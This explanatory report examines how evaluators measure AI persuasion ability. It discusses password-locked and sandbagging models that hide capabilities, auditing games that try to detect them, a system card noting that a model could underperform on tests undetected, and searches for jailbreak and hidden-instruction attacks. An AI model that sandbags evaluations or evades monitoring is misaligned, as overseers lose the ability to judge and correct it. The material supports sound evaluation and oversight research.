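Every search ends with a best prompt and its score, whether the audience was real or simulated. If a fresh sample of real people confirms the score, the prompt proves that the model has the ability no matter how many other prompts failed, because anyone who reuses the prompt can expect a similar effect on similar people.

Failing to find a prompt that elicits a capability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English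 dictionary is not. To show that a model lacks an ability, evaluators would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and they can only try some of them. The best score they find is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a persuasive effect above 10 percentage points. A confirmed effect well above 10 is enough to show that the model needs them. If the search finds an effect of only 8, the model may still need them, because the next prompt might add two points, as the information prompt did in the 2025 experiments.

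If evaluators sample their prompts at random from some source, such as a model that writes persuasion prompts, they can estimate an upper bound on the share of that source's prompts that would reach a given score. If 300 sampled prompts all stay below 10 points, the evaluators can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the source's prompts reach 10. If 1% did, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But one prompt in a thousand might still reach 10 points, and people who misuse models can share a prompt that works.

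Researchers have tried to judge how far the bound lies below a model's true capability by deliberately hiding abilities in models, comparing search methods, and extrapolating from existing scores.

### Abilities planted on purpose

An evaluator can't check how much a search has missed in an ordinary model, because nobody knows the model's full abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with a hidden ability that they could measure. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to copy strong answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The tasks were programming problems, competition maths, critiques of faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

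The usual password was an innocuous sentence telling the model to read the problem carefully, placed at both ends of the prompt. Most examples of weak answers had a wrong password in the prompt. Some of these wrong passwords were similar sentences about reading the questions carefully, so the model learned not to respond to close variants of the password.

This makes the password almost impossible to find by prompt search. A search improves by keeping prompts that score slightly better than the rest, but here a nearly correct prompt scores no better than a completely wrong one. If the password were ten random lower-case letters, the search would have to guess among about 141 trillion possibilities.

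Fine-tuning worked much better. On tasks with long answers, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because a model learns less from a one-letter answer than from a full solution. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when they had different passwords.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, as demonstrations, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below the level it reached with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations did not close the gap.

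They also tried reinforcement learning, which they ran without good demonstrations but with a way to recognise correct answers. This recovered most of the ability on programming and critiques, provided the locked model already gave some good answers. In maths, the model was so rarely right that there were few correct answers to reward.

Planted abilities may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones because the models had recently learned to do these tasks well. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that learned it later.

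### Looking for hidden abilities without the password

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which abilities they had hidden. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people without that knowledge could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a blue team had to identify those two.

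One of the two, called Cedar, was a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters that imitated an eight-billion-parameter Llama model unless it was given a password. The blue team had 160 hours of work for the first phase and relied mainly on prompts. They put worked examples in the prompt and tried sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Many of these prompts helped the honest models as much as they helped Cedar.

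The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. They said they were confident that Cedar was the only one fit to release, although the game's rules rewarded bold predictions.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. One correct demonstration per task restored Cedar's performance, and the team identified it as a hiding model. The other hiding model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking puzzles. The researchers later found that a single demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team had run out of time to try it.

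Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. An evaluator who suspects that a model is withholding persuasive ability therefore can't assume that training it on harmless essays will reveal that ability.

Training to stop the models refusing requests also failed, although Taylor and colleagues note that it had recovered planted abilities in *The Elicitation Game*.

A gain from fine-tuning may overstate what the prompts missed, because the training may also teach the model something new. Oak's password raised its hacking score by 13 points, much less than the demonstration did. One of the honest models also gained about 10 points on graduate-level science questions. If good fine-tuning adds almost nothing to the best prompt's score, that is some evidence that the prompt search missed little, but a large gain could come from either hidden ability or new learning.

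### No single method finds everything

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) looks inside models for another way to recover hidden abilities. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one word of the text to another. The researchers compared which heads tended to be active together when a model answered honestly and when it was told to answer badly. In all four models tested, heads that were normally active together became less closely linked when the model underperformed.

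They then switched off the heads whose links had weakened most. When Llama 3.3 70B was told to do badly on MMLU, it reached 20% accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt, and 47% when the selected heads were also switched off. Across all the models, switching off the heads lowered accuracy on honest answers by at most 1.25 percentage points.

They also reused two kinds of test model from *The Elicitation Game*, each in a base and an instruction-trained version. One kind was password-locked, and the other was "circuit-broken", meaning it was trained so that its internal activity is disrupted when it deals with the hidden material. The table shows each method's accuracy without the password.

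| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning with few parameters (LoRA) | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Training only the selected heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

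Niyigaba and colleagues emphasise how far their method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the two password-locked models. But five worked examples in the prompt, with no training, did about as well as their method on one model and better on the other. An evaluator could therefore have got round the password with an ordinary prompt, even though they couldn't have guessed it.

This reverses the pattern in the earlier studies, where fine-tuning worked and prompts were unreliable. Fine-tuning results varied a lot between runs here, and the locks may have differed in strength. Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that their own models were a poor test of prompting because they hadn't tried to make the models resist it. No method performed best on all four models in the table, so an evaluator who tries only one may miss an ability that another would have found easily.

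### Do these results carry over to persuasion?

All of these tests used tasks with clear right answers, or at least a reference answer. Persuasion has neither, so it is much harder to say what a correct demonstration would be. Conversations that changed people's minds are the obvious candidates, but training on them produced no detectable gain in the 2025 experiments.

Expert demonstrations may not help either. AI was already more persuasive than the elite debaters in the 2026 comparison, so fine-tuning a model on the debaters' conversations would be like training a locked model on answers from Llama 7B. The model might learn to argue like a debater and become less persuasive. If fine-tuning didn't make it more persuasive, the evaluators still couldn't conclude that their prompts had found its full ability.

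Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations, but it needs a reliable judge of success. Taylor and colleagues suggest it for open-ended tasks if such a judge is available. For persuasion, a reward model based on real conversations comes closest, and it improved open-source models by choosing among their replies. A simulated listener is cheaper, but training against one can teach a model to fabricate evidence.

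Researchers could check a search method before relying on it by training a strong persuader to reply like a weak one unless the prompt contains a password, then asking a second team to recover the ability without the password. Nobody seems to have published such a test. To test prompt search fairly, researchers would also need to hide the ability behind something easier to find than a password, such as a request for a particular style of argument.

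Such a test could require fairly few conversations if the hidden ability were large. The smallest model and the largest Llama in the 2025 experiments differed by 7.5 percentage points. By the earlier formula, detecting a difference of that size takes about 110 conversations per prompt. A method that failed to recover a hidden effect that large would be a poor choice for finding smaller ones.

### Comparing one search with another

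Evaluators can also rerun a test with better prompts and see how much the scores rise. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, did this with six models on seven benchmarks, four of them medical. They started from the prompts in HELM, a widely used evaluation framework that typically gives every model the same fixed prompt. They tried a more structured version of each prompt, asked the models to reason step by step, and ran two automatic optimisers. Both optimisers added worked examples, and one also rewrote the instructions.

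Average accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points with the best method for each model. The gain ranged from 2.3 points for o3-mini, which already reasons before answering, to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model. The models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

Some of those changes could be due to chance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% with the original prompts, but Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% with the best ones. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The change on grade-school maths is more convincing, because GPT-4o rose from 81.1% to 90.7% and overtook Gemini 2.0 Flash, which stayed at about 84%. Aali and colleagues also picked each model's best method by its test scores, which slightly inflates the gains.

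Most of the improvement came from a single step. This table gives the average accuracy across all the models and benchmarks.

| Prompting method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original HELM prompts | 60.5% |
| Structured prompts | 61.4% |
| Structured prompts with step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
| Automatic optimisers | 66.3% |

A search that levels off like this may be close to the best that prompts can do. But the optimisers ran only 16 and 13 trials, and all their prompts had the same form, an instruction with up to three worked examples. The table would not show gains from a completely different kind of prompt.

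Some results also differed from the average. On a test of following instructions, the optimisers raised Qwen3 4B's score from 75.3% with step-by-step reasoning to as much as 78.8%. On MMLU-Pro, one optimiser lowered Llama 3.3's score from 68.5% to 56.5%, below the original prompt's score. An evaluator who had run only that optimiser might have decided that prompts couldn't help this model.

In persuasion research, a search can seem to level off because the measurements are too noisy. Suppose each round of a search adds 1 percentage point, and the evaluators compare each new winning prompt with the previous one using 1,200 conversations per prompt. They would detect the improvement less than a quarter of the time. After three rounds, they might report that the search had stopped finding better prompts when it had actually gained 3 points. Comparing the newest winner with the one from three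 rounds earlier, using new participants, would be much more likely to reveal the gain.

### Forecasting prompts that nobody has tried

The scores of a sample of prompts can help forecast how well the best prompt in a larger sample would do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this that starts with each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. This probability is more informative than a single success or failure, because a prompt that fails ten times in a row may still have an elicitation probability of 1%.

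The highest elicitation probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds, the method assumes that, for large n,

ln(−ln Q(n)) = A − B ln n

where A and B are constants. In other words, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues estimate A and B from the ten highest scores in the sample and then extend the line.

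Suppose evaluators test 1,000 prompts that ask a model to argue for something it usually refuses to defend. The tenth-best prompt, which represents the best one in 100, succeeds 0.1% of the time. The best prompt, which represents the best one in 1,000, succeeds 1% of the time. For simplicity, the line here runs through only those two points.

| Best prompt in | −ln Q(n) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
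| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |

Each number in the middle column is two-thirds of the one above it. Nobody has seen a prompt that works more than 1% of the time, but the forecast suggests that someone who tried 100,000 similar prompts would find one that works about one time in eight.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Underestimating the risk is worse for safety than overestimating it, and across all sample sizes the method underestimated it in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

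They also forecast how different system prompts would affect a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. This is closer to a persuasion search, where the system prompt usually contains the strategy. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, rising to 14 when no prompt in the sample had made the model choose the bad option more than half the time.

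For persuasion, the method works best for testing willingness, because a program can check thousands of replies for an attempt to persuade. Measuring persuasive effect this way is much harder, because each score is an average over people and its random error can look like a trend. If all the prompts were equally good and each were tested in 80 conversations, luck alone would make the best of 100 score about 5.6 percentage points too high and the best of 1,000 about 7.2 points too high. Extrapolating from those two results would predict an advantage of almost 9 points for the best of 10,000, even though no prompt is better than another.

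The forecast also covers only prompts like those in the sample. Jones and colleagues assume that the prompts they test and the prompts people will later use come from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, and they did not test what happens when the kind of prompt changes.

If evaluators sample a thousand storytelling prompts, they may forecast the best score among a hundred thousand such prompts quite accurately. But if none of the thousand includes an instruction to use facts and evidence, the forecast can't include the gain from doing so. A password-locked model is the extreme case. Every prompt in the sample lacks the password, so evaluators can't tell from the scores what happens when someone includes it.

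An optimiser can look for unusual prompts directly instead of relying on random samples. Jones and colleagues point out that it can still miss a behaviour by searching among the wrong kind of prompts, or find one so rare that it would never come up in practice. Rarity matters less when someone is deliberately looking for a persuasive prompt, because they only have to find it once.

### Bounds from above and below

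A prompt search gives only a lower bound on ability, so evaluators would also like an upper bound. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to obtain both. The theory uses fixed lists of situations and possible responses. The behaviours the model can produce within a given budget form a region in the space of possible behaviours.

The inner bound consists of the behaviours that evaluators have elicited and mixtures of them. To get the outer bound, evaluators test the model with many scoring rules and work out a score it can't beat under each one. Together, these limits enclose the region of behaviours the model can produce. The gap between the bounds measures how much the evaluators could have missed, and they can stop searching when it is small enough.

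The gap also limits what they could have missed on tasks they never ran. If the gap is at most δ, and a new task's losses run from 0 to L, then the best loss within the inner bound and the best loss within the outer bound differ by at most

L × √a × δ

where a is the number of possible responses. With four responses, losses from 0 to 1 and a gap of 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1.

The outer bound is hard to obtain. Liu assumes that, on each test, the evaluators have already come within a known distance of the best possible score, but how close they have come is what they wanted to find out. The number of tests could also be enormous. For ten situations with two responses each, Liu's formula allows for more than 10²² tests to guarantee a gap of 0.1.

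Open-ended tasks are even harder to evaluate. Liu shows that if no exact situation has any real chance of recurring, no finite number of tests reduces the worst-case error. Conversations between a model and a stranger come close to meeting this condition, since hardly any two are the same.

For persuasion, the only certain upper bound comes from the rating scale. If the control group ends at an average of 49 out of 100, the persuasive effect can't be more than 51 points. An evaluator whose best prompt has a confirmed effect of 10.6 points could therefore report that the model's maximum effect is between 10.6 and 51 points, ignoring sampling error. That range would hardly help anyone decide whether to release a model, and trying more methods can narrow it only by raising the lower number.

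### What a report could state

Evaluators can't directly measure how much persuasive ability the search missed, so their report should give readers the information they need to judge it. The number of prompts isn't enough, because fifty rewordings of one instruction cover much less than ten different strategies. The report should also describe the kinds of prompt, who or what wrote them, and any that a simulated audience ruled out.

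The effort put into the search also matters, because the target depends on what someone else could do with similar resources. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard at the effort of a motivated bad actor, including fine-tuning, prompting and extra computing power when the model runs. It also notes that further improvement is always possible and that the appropriate amount of effort is an open question. A report can at least give the hours of work, the number of conversations, the cost and the team's skills, so that readers can compare them with what the people they are worried about could manage.

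Readers also need to know which methods the evaluators left out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a case in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold. Nothing suggests a gain of that size for persuasion, but a search over prompts can't rule out gains from fine-tuning or from choosing among several replies.

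A made-up report might read as follows:

> We tested 40 prompts covering eight strategies. Our staff wrote 16 and a language model wrote 24. The work took 300 hours and 30,000 conversations with British adults. In a new sample, the best prompt had an effect of 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.8. It beat the best prompt from three rounds earlier by 0.4 points, with a margin of error of 1.6. We did not fine-tune the model, choose among several replies, give it tools, or test conversations longer than 15 minutes.

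A reader could conclude that the model can move opinions by roughly 9 to 13 points in this setting, and that the last three rounds probably added no more than 2 points. For a group that can fine-tune the model, 11 points is only a starting estimate.

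## What do developers and institutes do when they test persuasion before release?

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they look for in a model and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI and Google both list harmful manipulation in their current frameworks. Only Google has defined a level of ability that would call for extra safeguards, and it describes that level as exploratory.

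OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the newer of the two. OpenAI (2026) released it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. It covers four "systemic" risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation include influence operations and election interference. For each of the other three risks, OpenAI defines three tiers of ability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It defines no tiers for manipulation and writes that monitoring models after release may address this risk better than testing them beforehand.

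Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings, and would be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale by doing so. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced this level in September 2025. According to *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for it, including some with human participants. The framework's latest update, in April 2026, added a lower set of levels for significant but not severe risks, which covers weapons and misaligned models but not manipulation.

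### What the law adds

Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), developers that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. OpenAI's governance framework is the public summary of its framework under the Code. The Code is probably why the summary includes manipulation, since OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its main framework a year earlier.

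Like the Act, the Code defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. That definition favours scoring prompts by how much they change beliefs and behaviour, rather than by how many manipulative cues they produce. Akbulut and colleagues want developers to measure the cues as well, partly because they can observe a model's behaviour before release more reliably than the harm it will cause.

California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law may encourage companies to promise little. The section on manipulation in OpenAI's framework would be hard to violate because it sets no threshold and commits the company to no particular test.

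### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's main safety document is its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped persuasion. OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

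- **Plausible.** There is an identifiable way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** Tests of the ability closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new.** Nobody could achieve the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at the same scale and cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

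OpenAI writes that persuasion does not fit the criteria and points to its definition of severe harm, but it does not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. The most likely is severity, because a campaign that swung an election could do great damage without killing anyone or causing a measurable financial loss. The last criterion is also a problem, because opinions usually shift slowly and can shift back. In the 2025 experiments, less than half of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

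Persuasion may also fail the measurability criterion. Experiments can measure changes of opinion quite well, but nobody knows how large an effect in a conversation with paid participants would signal a risk of severe harm. Persuasion is more likely to count as a net new risk, since no tool available in 2021 could argue with thousands of people at once and do better than expert debaters.

Persuasion is also missing from OpenAI's second list, "research categories", which covers abilities that do not meet all the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected strongly to the omission. He had considered the coverage of persuasion one of the best features of the first version, and wrote that similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. If he was right, Anthropic's framework did not cover persuasion at the time.

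One kind of persuasion remains on the second list. OpenAI's long-range autonomy category covers a model that can carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, including successful "social engineering", or tricking people into giving help or access. A thorough test would have to measure whether the model can deceive people. But it would involve a few targets who hold something the attacker needs, so the results would be weak evidence of whether the model could change the opinions of thousands of voters.

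### Monitoring or measurement?

Although OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, it still bans the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations that use its products, and supports technical standards for showing where online content came from. It argues that many of the problems require society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion from a core risk to a broader social and regulatory issue.

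Developers have good reasons to rely on monitoring. The main limit on persuasion in practice may be getting people's attention, which experiments with paid participants do not measure. A company that watches its own service can see what real campaigns are trying to do. Google shares some of this reasoning even though it has set a critical level. It argues against very costly measures to protect a highly manipulative model from theft, because the harm would arrive slowly and society could defend itself.

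Testing on people is also slow. DeepMind's manipulation study needed 10,101 participants for one model. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies. But evaluators have no automated test for persuasion that they can trust, because simulated people poorly predict which arguments work on real people.

However, monitoring works only if the company can recognise what it is looking for. Under the information prompt, a model argues calmly and with many facts, much as it would for a student preparing for a debate, so a monitor designed to detect guilt trips and false urgency would probably miss it. The company also can't monitor a model that someone runs on their own computers.

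OpenAI's decision is also hard to reconcile with how it treats other risks. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. It can't apply the same caution to manipulation because it has set no threshold for it.

The dispute depends largely on whether a test result would change what OpenAI does. If OpenAI would monitor for influence operations the same way no matter how persuasive a model was, a test would add little. But a much more persuasive model might justify closer checks on customers who give it political system prompts, and OpenAI would need a test to know it had such a model. OpenAI therefore has a stronger case against making release depend on a persuasion score than against measuring persuasion at all.

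### What the frameworks ask of a search

For the abilities it tracks, OpenAI sets a demanding standard of elicitation. Its tests are meant to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model. The company says it uses:

- the most capable settings
- a version of the model that almost never refuses
- the best available scaffolds, meaning the software and instructions built around a model
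- further training where attackers could do it too, for example because OpenAI is releasing the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

That list doesn't include a search over prompts, though a good scaffold would normally have well-written prompts. OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

A persuasion test that met this standard would be quite different from most published ones. It would use a model with its refusals removed, so evaluators would not mistake refusals for inability. If the company planned to release the weights, the test would also include training the model to persuade. But OpenAI applies the standard only to tracked abilities, which do not include persuasion, so it has not committed to testing persuasion this way.

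According to Fortune, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, welcomed the 2025 update overall but criticised it for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI does list opening a model to fine-tuning as a change that can require a new assessment. But a model that OpenAI fine-tunes itself will ordinarily need no extra safety measures if the original was below the "high" threshold. That exemption would be risky for persuasion, because FAR.AI found that further training could remove almost all of GPT-4o's remaining refusals to promote harmful acts.

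Google states its standard more loosely, saying it seeks to apply "appropriate" scaffolding, computing power and other improvements so that it tests the systems people are likely to build with the model. In a note on AI research abilities, it adds that other actors may put much more effort into eliciting abilities than Google puts into assessing risk, so its tests have to be conservative. This elicitation gap is especially relevant to persuasion, because a campaign could test prompts on far more people than any evaluator could recruit.

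Google's rules on retesting could also miss a rise in persuasive ability. It runs a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, then repeats it only for versions that have improved materially. It judges improvement from factors such as size and general benchmarks, and sometimes from lighter versions of its safety tests. In the 2025 experiments, new post-training alone seems to have made GPT-4o more persuasive. The researchers didn't report whether general benchmarks would have flagged the newer version, so this weakness is possible but hasn't been demonstrated.

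Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, was 17%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 39% in that category and 54% overall.

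The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company may test more or less than it has promised. They also cover every kind of risk, so Anthropic's first place is not evidence that it tests persuasion well. The assessment dates from December 2025, before the latest versions of Google's framework and OpenAI's governance framework.

In its assessment, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. This criticism also applies to Google's level for manipulation, whose definition doesn't specify how large a "substantial" change of belief is. An outsider who ran a better prompt search and found an effect of 15 percentage points couldn't tell from the definition whether the model had reached the level.

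Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. Google, for instance, considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. Six models from four companies have already out-persuaded expert humans, so each company could argue that another persuasive model adds little risk. The total risk could still grow if they all made this argument.

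Independent institutes make up for some of this. The UK AI Security Institute helped run the eight-prompt comparison, which remains the largest public test of persuasion prompts. But the commercial models in it were already available, so the results could not affect their release.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, when it released Astra, its most capable widely released model. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a model. This one opens with seven points about the safety of the launch, including Astra's hacking ability, its resistance to misuse and how well it follows restrictions. As expected, persuasion isn't among them, since OpenAI no longer tracks it.

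Some of the tests in the card deal with related behaviour. In one, OpenAI ran long, deliberately difficult conversations between Astra and simulated users to see whether the model's replies broke its policy on emotional reliance. Others measured how often the model misled users about its work, such as by claiming to have finished something it hadn't. These tests measure propensity, so a model could pass all of them and still be extremely persuasive when a system prompt told it to argue for a candidate.

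OpenAI searched for prompts that defeat Astra's safeguards. In one set of tests, automated attackers conversed with the model and adjusted their approach based on its answers. OpenAI reports the results by number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

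A developer could report persuasion in a similar way, giving the best confirmed effect after trying two, ten and fifty prompts. Readers could then see whether trying more prompts was still increasing the effect. However, testing that many prompts on people is expensive.

The card also reports that Astra could underperform on tests undetected when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that such findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, a low score on a persuasion test would be less reassuring from a model that can hide its abilities. OpenAI's policy is to use elicitation that overcomes the underperformance or to assume a cautious upper bound, but it isn't clear how anyone would do either for persuasion.

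### How far below the threshold was Gemini 3 Pro?

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model did not reach the critical level for harmful manipulation. Google found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly better than earlier models. The model also stayed below Google's "alert threshold", a lower level that warns that a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment. The summary of results gives the number of cybersecurity challenges solved but no figures for manipulation.

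Google's statement that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the critical level for manipulation implies that Google could rule this out, which is a stronger claim than finding no evidence of danger. Under its own rules, if Google can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it has to say so and add safeguards. It did this for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, when it couldn't at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level for weapons. It concluded that the model had not reached that level only after further analysis.

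The evidence came from the kind of human experiment that Akbulut and colleagues later described in full. Google DeepMind (2026) calls these experiments the foundation of how it tests its models for manipulation. The experiments compared only two kinds of system prompt, so they amount to a very small prompt search.

The 2025 experiments give a rough idea of how much a search this small can miss. If the researchers had picked two of their eight prompts at random, they would have had a one-in-four chance of including the best one, the information prompt. On average, the better of the two would have fallen about 1.2 percentage points short of the information prompt, more than a tenth of its effect. DeepMind's researchers chose their prompts deliberately and measured different outcomes, so the calculation doesn't apply directly to Gemini. But adding the information prompt as a third condition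 would be an obvious improvement.

The comparison with earlier models is also weak evidence. Its margins of error were so wide that a real increase could have been reported as "no significant uplift". If Google used the same prompts for every model, it may also have underestimated how persuasive the newest one is, just as mediocre prompts made GPT-4.5's lead over the older GPT-4o look much smaller than it was.

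Whether a model reaches an alert threshold also depends on where Google sets it. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on some biology tests but did not reach it, apparently because Google had since revised its framework to focus more on real-world harm.

That focus matters even more for manipulation, because a model reaches the critical level only if its ability would be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The experiments could not test this because they avoided real harm. Google relied on its experts to identify the areas where severe harm seemed least unlikely, and it acknowledges that research is at an early stage. Its conclusion may well be correct, because even a very persuasive model might not cause harm on that scale. But the conclusion would then depend mainly on expert judgement about harm, and a search over two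 kinds of prompt does little to support it.
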